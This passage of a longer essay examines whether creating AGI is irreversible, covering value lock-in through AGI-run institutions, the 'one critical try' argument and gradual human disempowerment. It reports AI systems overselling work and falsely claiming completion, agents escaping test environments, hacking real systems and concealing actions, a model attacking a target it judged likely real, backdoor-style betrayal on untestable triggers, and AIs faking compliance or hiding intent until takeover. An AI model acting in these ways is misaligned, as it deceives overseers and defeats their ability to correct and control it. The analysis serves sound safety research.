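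In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi argue that people could uninvent nuclear weapons. Textbook physics would survive disarmament, but building a bomb also takes tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. This knowledge is lost when the people who have it die, unless they have trained successors. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet physicists still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it, partly because their country was rebuilding after the war. By the 1990s, the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers. The journal version, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), adds that the weapons would be uninvented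 only in a qualified sense, since a later generation could invent them again.

AGI would probably be harder to uninvent than the bomb. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of explicit knowledge as what people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy, for instance as computer files. A trained AI model is a computer file. Someone who steals it can run it without understanding how it works, whereas nobody could build a bomb from Fuchs's sketch without understanding how the bomb worked. Training a better model still takes tacit skill, but Narayanan and Kapoor put the number of people who know how to build AI in the hundreds of thousands. Running many copies of a very capable model, however, takes large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few factories can make. In that respect AGI is more like the real bomb, which needs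 scarce plutonium, than the bomb Bostrom imagines, which needs only materials like glass and batteries.

While a single company holds the only copy of an AGI, it can delete that copy, though rivals may be close behind. Once the file is public, neither the company nor any government can recall it. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) treats this release as the decisive moment and argues that, whether deliberate or through a breach, it would make any guardrails practically worthless. The remaining way to keep people from using AGI would be to control the chips it runs on, which would get harder as chips become cheaper and more common.

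Even if nobody can uninvent AGI, it follows only that the knowledge of how to build it is permanent. Chemists know how to make leaded petrol and nerve gas, but no country's drivers rely on leaded petrol, and no economy depends on nerve gas. Permanent knowledge does not determine whether society will depend on AGI, who will control it, or which values will guide the future.

Dependence would build up slowly and unevenly. A hospital that lets software read all its scans can go back as long as it still employs radiologists who can do the work, or can hire some. Once the last of them have retired and medical schools have stopped training more, the hospital can't go back by itself, though a government could still pay to rebuild the profession. Pols and Romijn describe this kind of tipping point, at which a community can no longer reverse a change by itself but a larger body still can. They add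 that when a community becomes poorer, changes it could once have afforded to undo become irreversible for it, even if the changes are no bigger. People can at least limit dependence in advance. The hospital could, for instance, keep paying a few radiologists to read scans so that it could still go back.

A shift in control is irreversible mainly for the people who lose it. If one government or company used AGI to gain power over everyone else, it could still choose to give that power up. The others would not have that choice, and trying to regain control might mean fighting a war they were certain to lose. The shift would become irreversible for them once they could no longer overrule whoever held power, which might happen well before anyone tried to. If the AI itself held power, all of humanity would have lost control.

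Values are a stranger case, because changing them back might be easy. Imagine a society whose citizens all hold the same values and raise or design their successors to share them. They could change course at any time but would never want to. MacAskill thinks such cases are central to what people mean by lock-in, even though nothing physically prevents an escape. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition covers them only because, under it, reversing a change requires a group with the will to do so. The people who lost out would be those who would have wanted something else, and many of them would never exist, so nobody would be there to complain. The values would become irreversible when the last people able to change them stopped wanting to, which might be hard to tell apart from ordinary agreement.

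### The objection that all history is irreversible

A sceptic can reply that none of this makes AGI special, since nobody can undo the invention of writing or Columbus's voyage either. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, grants that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working has lost those working hours forever. Pols and Romijn add that one can equally say that no change is irreversible, because people could in principle undo the effects of any change given enough time, energy and resources. Neither sense of the word helps someone decide whether to build AGI, because the first applies to every change and the second to none.

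Sunstein finds two concerns behind claims that environmental damage is irreversible. Sometimes people want to keep their choices open until they know more. In other cases, such as the extinction of a species, they fear losing something that differs in kind from the goods they might weigh against it, though Sunstein does not claim that its value is infinite. Neither concern applies to an afternoon spent playing tennis instead of working, since the player can work tomorrow and one afternoon is much like another. Pols and Romijn similarly describe the harm as a permanently poorer set of options for surviving and flourishing. So the useful question about AGI is how many worthwhile options it would close, and for whom.

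By that standard, an irreversible change can also be good. Pols and Romijn cite education, which nobody can take back and which usually gives people more choices. Writing made a great many later developments possible and closed off very little, except perhaps some of the skills of oral poets. AGI might do the same if it cured diseases and left people free to decide what to do with their longer lives. People tend to miss this because the word "irreversible" carries a judgement. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) found in their review of environmental research, *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, that "irreversibility" often has a normative as well as a descriptive side.

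MacAskill adopts a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which some feature of the world is locked in once far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. This measures what will probably happen, whereas Pols and Romijn measure what people can choose. People can lose their options without the outcome becoming predictable, as when a driver's steering and brakes fail on an icy hill and nobody can say where the car will stop. Anyone who calls AGI both irreversible and completely unpredictable therefore cannot claim that it would lock anything in, because lock-in makes the future easier to predict, but they could still claim that people would lose the ability to control what happens.

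MacAskill expects the range of possible futures to narrow this century. He estimates that the variance in how good the long-run future might be will fall by about a third, mostly because of things other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, and history seems to be evidence against it, since empires and religions that looked permanent have usually changed or vanished. He replies that a long period of change can still end in a permanent state, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably for a while but always settles in one slot.

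The comparison shows only that a long period of change can end. A roulette ball settles because friction slows it, so anyone who expects history to settle has to identify what would slow change. MacAskill's main candidates are technologies that would let rulers live beyond a natural lifespan, choose their successors' values and leave behind institutions that reliably carry out their wishes.

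## Institutions run by AGI and the permanent fixing of values

Most rulers who wanted to shape the distant future had to leave the work to successors, who then did as they liked. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would remove this obstacle by letting people build institutions that could pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They stress that their claim is about feasibility, and say little about how likely anyone is to do it.

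Most of the metaphors that describe creating AGI as irreversible depend on superintelligence, but this argument requires only AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the right stabilising technology might take longer to develop than AGI.

### How an institution could outlast its founders

The founders' values have to be stored somehow. A written constitution can do this, but once the founders are dead, nobody can ask them how it applies to a case they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose storing a mind, which could be a brain emulation (a detailed simulation of a particular person's brain) or an AGI that had spent a long time discussing hard cases with the founders. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret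 the American constitution.

A digital mind is a long string of bits, and spare copies protect it from damage. Suppose each copy of a bit has a one in a thousand chance of flipping in a given year, and a computer compares the copies once a year and restores the majority value. With three copies, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. With five, it is wrong about once in a hundred million, and with nine, about once in eight trillion. Better error-correcting codes give the same protection with much less storage. This calculation is correct only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them far apart, since one meteor could destroy a whole data centre.

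The institution would also need staff. Regimes often fall when soldiers, police or officials stop obeying, but AGI systems could do all of their jobs. The systems would have to be aligned, meaning they really tried to achieve the institution's goals. Finnveden and colleagues think this would be easier than the alignment problem AI companies face, because the systems would not need to be more capable than people, and an institution that already dominated the world could ban faster rivals and take its time testing.

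An AGI's values could change even if they were stored perfectly, because an AI changes as it learns about the world. Error correction doesn't prevent this, since it only fixes accidental changes to the data. People seem to hold their values as a mix of habits and intuitions, and if AGI does too, new experience could shift them. The institution would therefore keep resetting its AGI workers to a version it had tested. For a difficult decision, it would restart several copies of the original mind, brief each one differently, let them argue and take a majority vote. If some argument reliably changed the copies' minds, a cautious institution could train simple AI systems to recognise the argument and keep it away from everyone. In the extreme case, it could forbid philosophy, or halt technological progress so that no new dilemmas arose.

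The remaining danger is that somebody or something destroys the institution. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it has uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up. It could then watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or leaving for space without permission. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about ten dollars an hour, so a much richer economy could probably afford an AI guard for every person alive.

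Natural disasters are a bigger problem for the argument than they first appear. Finnveden and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of ending civilisation for good. At that rate, a civilisation has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years, so the argument depends on AI being hardier than people. It probably would be, since it could run on nuclear power while dust blocked out the sun, and no germ could infect it. Finnveden and colleagues accept that alien civilisations, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources, and physical upheavals on the scale of the universe remain limits.

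They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, and those about alignment and drift less certain. Leaving aliens aside, they think a society could more likely than not be stable for a trillion years, and consider it safe to say the chance is at least 20 per cent. They are more confident about millions of years on Earth, because an institution could remain stable for that long even if it stagnated completely.

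### Other ways to make values last

MacAskill adds several mechanisms that could work with or without such an institution. Immortal rulers would not need successors. He imagines Stalin filling every seat on the Politburo and every post in the army with copies of his mind or AI imitations of it. A dictator who could design citizens to share the regime's values could do without secret police, because the citizens would sincerely approve of the regime. People might also alter their own minds, as when a believer chooses to become unable to doubt.

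Settling space could make a distribution of power permanent. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims one first can keep it. MacAskill estimates that in minutes or hours the sun gives off enough energy to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy at close to the speed of light. Settlement could therefore begin soon after an intelligence explosion.

A world government would not need all of this technology at the start. If it is secure for ten years, it can use that time to make itself secure for the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure the following forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether the government lasts forever depends on how its risk of falling changes from one period to the next. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per period, the government has about a 17 per cent chance of surviving the first seventeen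 periods, which total 1.3 million years, but it will eventually fall. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves with each period, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

MacAskill estimates that the variance of the future's value will fall by a third this century, which is a smaller change than these scenarios suggest. Suppose the future could only be good or bad, with even odds today. A fall of a third would mean that by 2100 a well-informed observer would typically put the odds at about 79 to 21, one way or the other. This century would then matter enormously, but a good deal would still be undecided at its end.

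In the book that preceded the essay, MacAskill compared society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) disputes his view that history moves from early plasticity to rigidity, calling it contentious. Glass can also be melted again, so the metaphor does not imply permanence. Society would stay fixed only if something prevented later people from reshaping it.

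### Whether AI could be reliable enough

An institution with a constant risk of failure has an even chance of lasting a million years only if that risk is below about one in 1.4 million per year. Nobody has evidence that any AI system is that reliable. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the AI researcher Owain Evans called existing alignment impressive but nowhere near reliable enough for AGI. He had found, for instance, that Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI.

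Finnveden's institution could spend centuries on the problem, unlike the companies that built these systems in a hurry, but only once it dominated the world. It would probably have used AI to reach that position while its rivals were still racing, and any fault its systems picked up along the way might then affect the design of the tests. If alignment failed badly at that stage, Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned AI would end up in charge, which would also be permanent.

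A system could also pass every test and still betray the institution when it receives a signal that the testers cannot produce. One such signal is the prime factors of an enormous number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. Finnveden and colleagues propose having other AI systems supervise it whenever such an unprecedented input appears, and inspecting its internal workings for signs of disloyalty. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to spend heavily could build AGI transparent enough for this.

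### Whether a restarted mind keeps its values

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment directly relevant to resets. The researchers put language models in charge of a simulated hedge fund with orders to maximise profit, then used news and messages to pressure them to favour companies with low emissions. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini followed its orders, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had the models continue from the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Several adopted the drift, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently went back to maximising profit.

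That complicates a plan to restart an original mind and tell it what its successors have been doing, because the briefing can pass on the drift that the restart was supposed to remove. The evidence is limited, since newer models may do better and a second simulation, of a hospital emergency room, suggested that the effect varies a lot with the setting. Finnveden and colleagues would also give different copies different briefings, though the source of each briefing could still pass on drift.

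Majority voting helps only if most of the voters are right. Suppose nine copies of an AGI judge a case independently. If each has a 10 per cent chance of having drifted, the majority is wrong less than once in a thousand cases. If the case gives each copy a 60 per cent chance of judging wrongly, the majority is wrong 73 per cent of the time, and adding more copies makes it worse. Existing systems do seem to drift in a particular direction. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that programming agents were much more likely to break an instruction that went against strongly held values, such as security and privacy, than one that agreed with them. An institution whose rules conflicted with its staff's strongly held values could not rely on a vote to correct such drift.

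Repeated upgrades might be riskier still, and a million years would allow a great many of them. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal explore the hypothesis that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if its developers use alignment tests to choose each one, as long as those tests are fixed and unreliable. Clymer doesn't think this always holds.

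Robin Hanson, the economist who doubted Vinge's explosion, had raised a broader objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He pointed out that immortality does not bring stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly, and software never dies but "consistently rots". Software rots largely because the systems around it change while the file stays the same. An institution could prevent that by freezing its surroundings as well, but it would then cope badly with surprises. That might be acceptable on Earth, but to last for trillions of years the institution would have to leave before the sun made the planet uninhabitable. Leaving would take technology that nobody has yet, and developing it would mean learning new things.

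### Competition and moral reflection

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists what has stopped past rulers from keeping things as they were. They and their subjects died, they couldn't monitor everything, natural events interfered, and some governments wanted to improve things. Karnofsky thinks advanced technology could greatly weaken all of these sources of change. He is less sure that it would weaken competition, because a government with total control at home can still be attacked from abroad.

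Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, modelled what competition does to values once control ends. In their model, AI systems reproduce by copying, and systems that help people make fewer copies. Suppose they make 5 per cent fewer, people treat helpful and selfish systems alike, and 50 generations of AI pass for every human generation. Within one human generation, the ratio of helpful to selfish systems falls to 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent, of its starting value. This does not refute Finnveden and colleagues, because a dominant institution would never mean to relax its control, but it does show how far values could shift if that control lapsed.

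Control can also backfire while it lasts. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, inspectors misjudge a tenth of the systems they examine. Systems that really comply then win only if the penalty for failing inspection removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a system's copies. Systems that ignore the rules do better under a lighter penalty, and systems that merely look compliant win under a heavier one, because the honest ones still suffer from the inspectors' mistakes. A very strict institution might therefore end up staffed by systems that pass its tests without really complying. Finnveden and colleagues would answer that exact copying and frequent resets leave very little variation for selection to act on.

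Hanson thinks the scenario requires one power to take over the world, which he thinks could happen only through a sudden leap by a single AI project. He doubts such a leap will happen. In his later essay, MacAskill describes cases that don't require a takeover. A country could fix its own constitution and keep its share of the world, and two countries could have AI enforce a treaty between them. Karnofsky suggests that the great powers might divide up the galaxy and promise not to attack each other. Hanson adds that any ruler of Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. That would prevent values from being fixed forever, but they could still last far longer than a million years.

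Moral reflection within an institution could change the values it was set up to preserve. If careful thinkers reach similar moral conclusions wherever they start, an institution that allowed serious philosophy would end up with those conclusions whatever its founders wanted. Finnveden and colleagues concede that many different value systems could then be stable only in institutions that refused to investigate certain questions. This offers little reassurance, because the founders most likely to fix their values permanently are probably also the least interested in hearing objections to them. In a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, MacAskill argued that a sole ruler is less likely to reflect well, because people improve their views by having to justify them to others.

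### Whether anyone would want it

Many people in history have tried to eliminate values that rivaled their own. MacAskill gives the example of Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, which killed about 200,000 people. The sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But wanting to destroy a rival creed is very different from wanting to bind oneself for a million years, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps almost nobody would choose an institution that they could not change if they changed their minds.

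They also expect gentler motives to matter. Many groups would like to rule out certain weapons permanently, or to guarantee basic rights. If AGI compressed decades of upheaval into a year, leaders would need unusually stable institutions just to remain safe for the rest of their lives, and extending that stability might then take little extra effort. Hanson (2025) hints at another motive in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*. He argues that fears about the unpredictable values of AI apply equally to human descendants, whose values will also change. Someone who finds that change intolerable has a reason to want lock-in even without dangerous AI. Hanson doubts that all influence must come early, because people might go on rewarding good behaviour and responding to bad behaviour for a long time. In Lo and Zhao's model, this can work if AI still depends on people and people can tell which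 systems deserve the reward.

If societies can enter lock-in but not leave it, lock-in becomes more likely over time. A society with a 0.1 per cent chance each year of entering a permanently stable state has a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a thousand years, and a 99 per cent chance within five thousand. The calculation fails if the yearly chance falls towards zero. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that many possible futures would then have become permanently unlikely, so some stabilising would already have happened.

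In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse note that AI could enforce an agreement indefinitely, even after both parties had come to regret it. Preventing such outcomes may require strong institutions, but Hanson warns that any central power able to limit competition between values could itself cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent. MacAskill told Wiblin that he opposes fixing today's best guesses about values and would prefer to fix a process of deliberation, as the American constitutional convention did. If there has to be a joint AGI project, he would like several democracies to run it, because they are unlikely to all turn authoritarian. This would reduce the danger Hanson describes but not remove it, since the governments would still be a central power if they agreed with each other.

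### Unpredictable beforehand, predictable afterwards

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as a sharp fall in the number of likely long-run outcomes, as judged by an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations. Without this condition, simply learning about an outcome that was already settled would count as lock-in. Opening a sealed envelope, for example, reduces the reader's uncertainty without changing what the letter says.

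Ord defined lock-in as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because it depends on who is supposed to be able to change them, which is hard to specify when someone has built an AI to dislike certain changes. They admit that their own definition has the drawback of treating a society that rashly made its first guess permanent the same as one that thought for centuries, remained open to argument, and was unlikely to change its mind. MacAskill notes that their definition also sets no clear threshold, since nobody has said how far the uncertainty must fall to count as lock-in.

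*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses "lock-in" to mean that a set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes dominant and persistent, which can happen without any dominant institution. AI systems learn opinions from people, influence what people think, and then learn from those changed opinions. The paper reports sudden, sustained drops in diversity after releases of new GPT models. This is evidence that opinions can narrow, but a drop that has lasted a few years is far from permanent, and developers could train the next model differently.

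Lock-in makes the future easier to predict, but only once it has happened. Suppose the first AGI institution is equally likely to adopt any of a hundred constitutions. Beforehand, a forecaster has a 1 per cent chance of naming the right one. If the adopted constitution then has a 99 per cent chance of lasting a million years, anyone who reads it can predict the law that far ahead with 99 per cent confidence. Creating AGI could therefore be both irreversible and unpredictable, if "unpredictable" means that nobody can tell in advance which values will be fixed.

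Karnofsky divides the long-run future into three types, and these differ in when a forecast becomes possible.

| Long-run future | What decides its character | Foreseeable before AGI? | Foreseeable afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate lock-in | The choices of whoever is in power | No, unless one knows who will win and what they want | Yes |
| Unrestrained competition | Selection for the most ambitious, productive and aggressive | Yes, in outline | Yes, in outline |
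| Lasting dynamism | Events that nobody controls | No | No |

Competition could produce the most predictable of the three futures, even though people often cite it as a reason to expect perpetual change. Karnofsky suggests that perpetual change may require specific measures to preserve diversity and prevent the other two outcomes, and those measures would have to last. Finnveden and colleagues likewise describe institutions that resist every source of change except a few approved ones, such as voting or moral reflection. If a constitution guaranteed free elections for a million years, people could be almost certain that a vote would take place in the year 500,000 without being able to predict the winner.

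## Loss of human control as a point of no return

People would have to deliberately create an institution that fixes its values for a million years, but they could also lose the ability to change course without anyone intending it. AI systems might one day successfully resist correction, or society might gradually stop depending on people and so stop responding to them.

### One critical try

Yudkowsky has long argued that people will get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this central to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online supplement includes *A Closer Look at Before and After*, which divides the development of AI into two periods. In the "Before" period, AI is too weak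 to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, so developers can make mistakes and try again. In the "After" period, it could do these things if it preferred to. Developers have to align AI in the first period, and the alignment has to hold in the second.

The argument depends on a difference between the systems people can safely test and those that could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine testing whether a co-worker, Bob, would make a good dictator by first making him the mock dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour reveals little about what he would do with an army. Developers could try to trick an AI into believing it had a real chance to seize power, but an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than the one that worries them. They could also examine its internal workings, but they would then be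 relying on a theory of how minds change as they become more capable, which nobody could test safely either.

The argument also depends on the failure being irreversible. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler contrasts AI developers with pilots who risk only their own lives. When a test flight kills the pilot, colleagues can study the wreckage and build a better aircraft, but a failed superintelligence would also kill the colleagues who could learn from it.

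Being able to correct mistakes doesn't remove the problem, because a mistake may damage the means of correction. Yudkowsky's example in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* is the Viking 1 lander, which could receive new software by radio from Earth. In November 1982, after six years on Mars, it received an update meant to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and engineers never regained contact.

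Yudkowsky says his argument does not require a sudden leap in AI's abilities, though critics sometimes read it that way. In May 1940 the German army took days to get through the Ardennes forest, crossing the border one battalion after another. France could watch this happening but had no time to rebuild its defences. In his sense, a country has one try at a war if a bad enough defeat would end the country, even if it could survive many small ones.

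Having only one try makes a task harder, but not hopeless. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on the first attempt, two months after Apollo 10 had rehearsed the mission down to about 15 kilometres above the surface. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try when they have strong theories, but they think AI researchers have nothing comparable. The one-try argument therefore shows how reliable an alignment method would have to be. The conclusion that everyone would die also depends on the claim that researchers understand AI too poorly to reach that standard.

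### Whether weaker systems would fail first

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether a first critical try has to happen at all. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), he ties it to the first time, if any, that AI systems gain a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. People might never let that happen if power depends on what they permit, as Narayanan and Kapoor maintain. Carlsmith adds that even if it does happen, people can learn from earlier failures that are not fatal.

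How much developers can learn from their models' good behaviour depends on whether a dangerous flaw would be visible early. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer's models are disposed to seize power, and that if they are, the flaw is equally likely to be one of two kinds. The first kind has a 50 per cent chance of becoming visible in each generation of models. The second stays hidden until a takeover would succeed. After five generations with no sign of trouble, the developer can almost rule out the first kind. But the chance that the models are dangerous has fallen only from 50 to 34 per cent, and it will never fall below a third, however many more generations behave well.

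The dispute is largely about how likely an AI is to wait before trying to take control. In an online discussion, *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one participant thought this very unlikely, because a model would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks, and care enough about its successors to wait for them to act. This participant expected increasingly large failures instead, so that if disaster came, people would have "had many shots and missed them all". Another pointed out that an AI with only a 10 per cent chance of success might try anyway because it expected more powerful systems later, and that this attempt would warn people.

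The alignment researcher Sam Marks, quoted in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, argues that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to improve their methods. Anthropic has described a procedure in which it audits a model several times during training. If it finds signs of misalignment, it looks for the cause, rewinds part of the training and tries again. This should work well against flaws that are easy to detect. But when a warning sign disappears after retraining, developers still have to work out whether they have removed the flaw or only its symptoms.

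Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, doubts that there will be a clean break between AI weak enough to study and AI strong enough to take over. Without such a break, each generation of AI could help make the next one safe. The story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives his doubt some support. Its fictional AI, Sable, can solve the Riemann hypothesis when it finishes training, and goes on to conquer the world. A mathematician working with Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, and AI has not taken over. An AI can evidently have Sable's mathematical ability without having all its other abilities.

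But if AI ever becomes able to take over, there will be a first system that can, and it may be only slightly more capable than the one before. Apollo's engineers could rely on their rehearsal because the Moon's gravity is the same whether or not a spacecraft lands. An AI may behave differently once it has a real chance of taking over.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. In July a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI software. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), OpenAI said the following month that agents had escaped from restricted test environments, worked together and broken into the company's own systems, and in some cases tried to conceal what they were doing.

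OpenAI's account omitted another group of its agents, which had taken over a German-language coding wiki and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits there. Nolan (2026), a reporter at Fortune, writes that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, although employees had known for weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports the company's explanation that the event resembled ones it had already disclosed. OpenAI also said that standards for sharing such incidents were overdue. Days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached a dozen more websites.

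According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a cybersecurity exercise connected to the internet. Several models, including Claude Mythos 5, followed instructions to attack what they were told was a simulation and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic called their actions misaligned but narrow in scope. The models kept to the exercise, did not coordinate or hide evidence, and in some cases tried to stop.

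Anthropic then edited a record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real, and gave it to Mythos 5 again. The model acknowledged that real harm was now more likely, but still attacked. This reflects badly on the model but is mildly encouraging about testing, because the model's behaviour changed less between a supposed simulation and an apparently real target than Bob's might. However, the model had no prospect of taking over anything, so the result is weak evidence of what an AI with that prospect would do.

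Both companies could correct the failures they found because people still controlled the computers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a detector the company built that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a human. Detection had been much slower. The wiki edits went back to mid-May, and the public learned of them in September. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search of old records, months after the first disclosures, for runs that had reached the open internet.

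These incidents support the critics' prediction that AI would fail in visible ways long before it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares would also expect them, since in their account people can correct mistakes throughout the period they call Before. The attempts at concealment are harder to interpret because investigators know only about the ones that failed, so they cannot calculate how often such attempts succeed.

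Outsiders depend heavily on the companies for evidence. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that published less would therefore look safer. The wiki incident is a partial exception, because a group of researchers documented the agents' activity themselves. In the book's story, by contrast, nobody suspects that an AI is behind Sable's attacks, which Kraus had called unrealistic.

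### Losing influence gradually

People could lose control even if no AI ever disobeyed an instruction. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will. People influence these systems deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, and also simply by being needed. The second influence is easy to overlook because it has always been present, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more.

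In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. Firms therefore need people both to make things and to buy them. If AI did the work more cheaply, most people would lose their wages, and firms would have less reason to make what those people want. The change might be hard to notice at first. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete.

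States need people's taxes as well as the obedience of soldiers, police and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, whose rulers can ignore the public because they don't depend on its taxes. Two cases suggest that people's influence can outlast their economic usefulness. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich countries spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run the country, and states with many pensioners still depend on other people's work, so neither case shows what would happen if a state did not need its people.

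Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could write, spread and select ideas for one another, a harmful idea could flourish without human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably while making a smaller share of decisions. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the states around them. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain even food or energy because AI-run businesses can outbid them. Ownership might not protect people for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of English landowners, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost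 power to entrepreneurs.

If people handed over control gradually, nobody could name the day the process became irreversible. A ministry with fifty offices might automate them one at a time. It could restaff the first office from the other forty-nine, and the second almost as easily. By the fiftieth, nobody would be left who knew the work. The steps would all be about the same size, and the ministry could reverse any one of them on its own, but not all fifty together.

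The ministry might also stop at the thirtieth office. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving while organisations still needed people for some essential tasks, those people would keep some bargaining power.

### Whether rivals and institutions would prevent it

Many people hope that competing AI systems would keep each other in check. Kraus points out that billions of capable AI agents might exist by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, and that alignment might not have to be perfect to stop them from colluding on a large scale. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such a scheme has to work the first time. People could test it on weaker systems, but if it failed with systems strong enough to take over, they could not try again.

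Their reply is correct but incomplete. A scheme that fails only if many systems fail at once may still be much safer than one that relies on a single system. How much safer depends on how different the systems are, since copies of one model probably share its flaws. Competition also protects people only if some of the competitors are on their side. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, observes that European empires conquered much of the world while fighting each other.

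Competition helps even less against gradual disempowerment because it is one of the causes, as in Aguirre's example of the executive. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence markets, states and public opinion have on one another can work against people as well as for them. The state may restrain the market, and public opinion may restrain the state, but the tobacco industry used its profits to sway both governments and public attitudes.

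A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the government instead of the labour market, and the government would no longer need their taxes.

The most direct objection is that institutions can take back powers they have granted, and sometimes do. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled against SyRI, a government system that flagged people as likely to commit benefit fraud, and the government stopped using it. The court was independent, citizens could bring a case, and officials could still look for fraud by other means. Gradual disempowerment would weaken all of these conditions, though probably at different rates.

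Kulveit and colleagues recommend such measures, including compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on what AI may own. They expect these to serve mostly as stopgaps, because people gain more by getting round the rules as AI becomes more valuable. If a cautious country grows by 3 per cent a year and an otherwise similar rival that lets AI run its economy grows by 6 per cent, the rival's economy will be about twice as large after 24 years. The cautious country might accept that its citizens live less comfortably than the rival's, but find it much harder to accept the gap if the rival spent the difference on its army. An agreement between the two countries would remove much of this pressure, and Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene.

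### A point of no return before AGI

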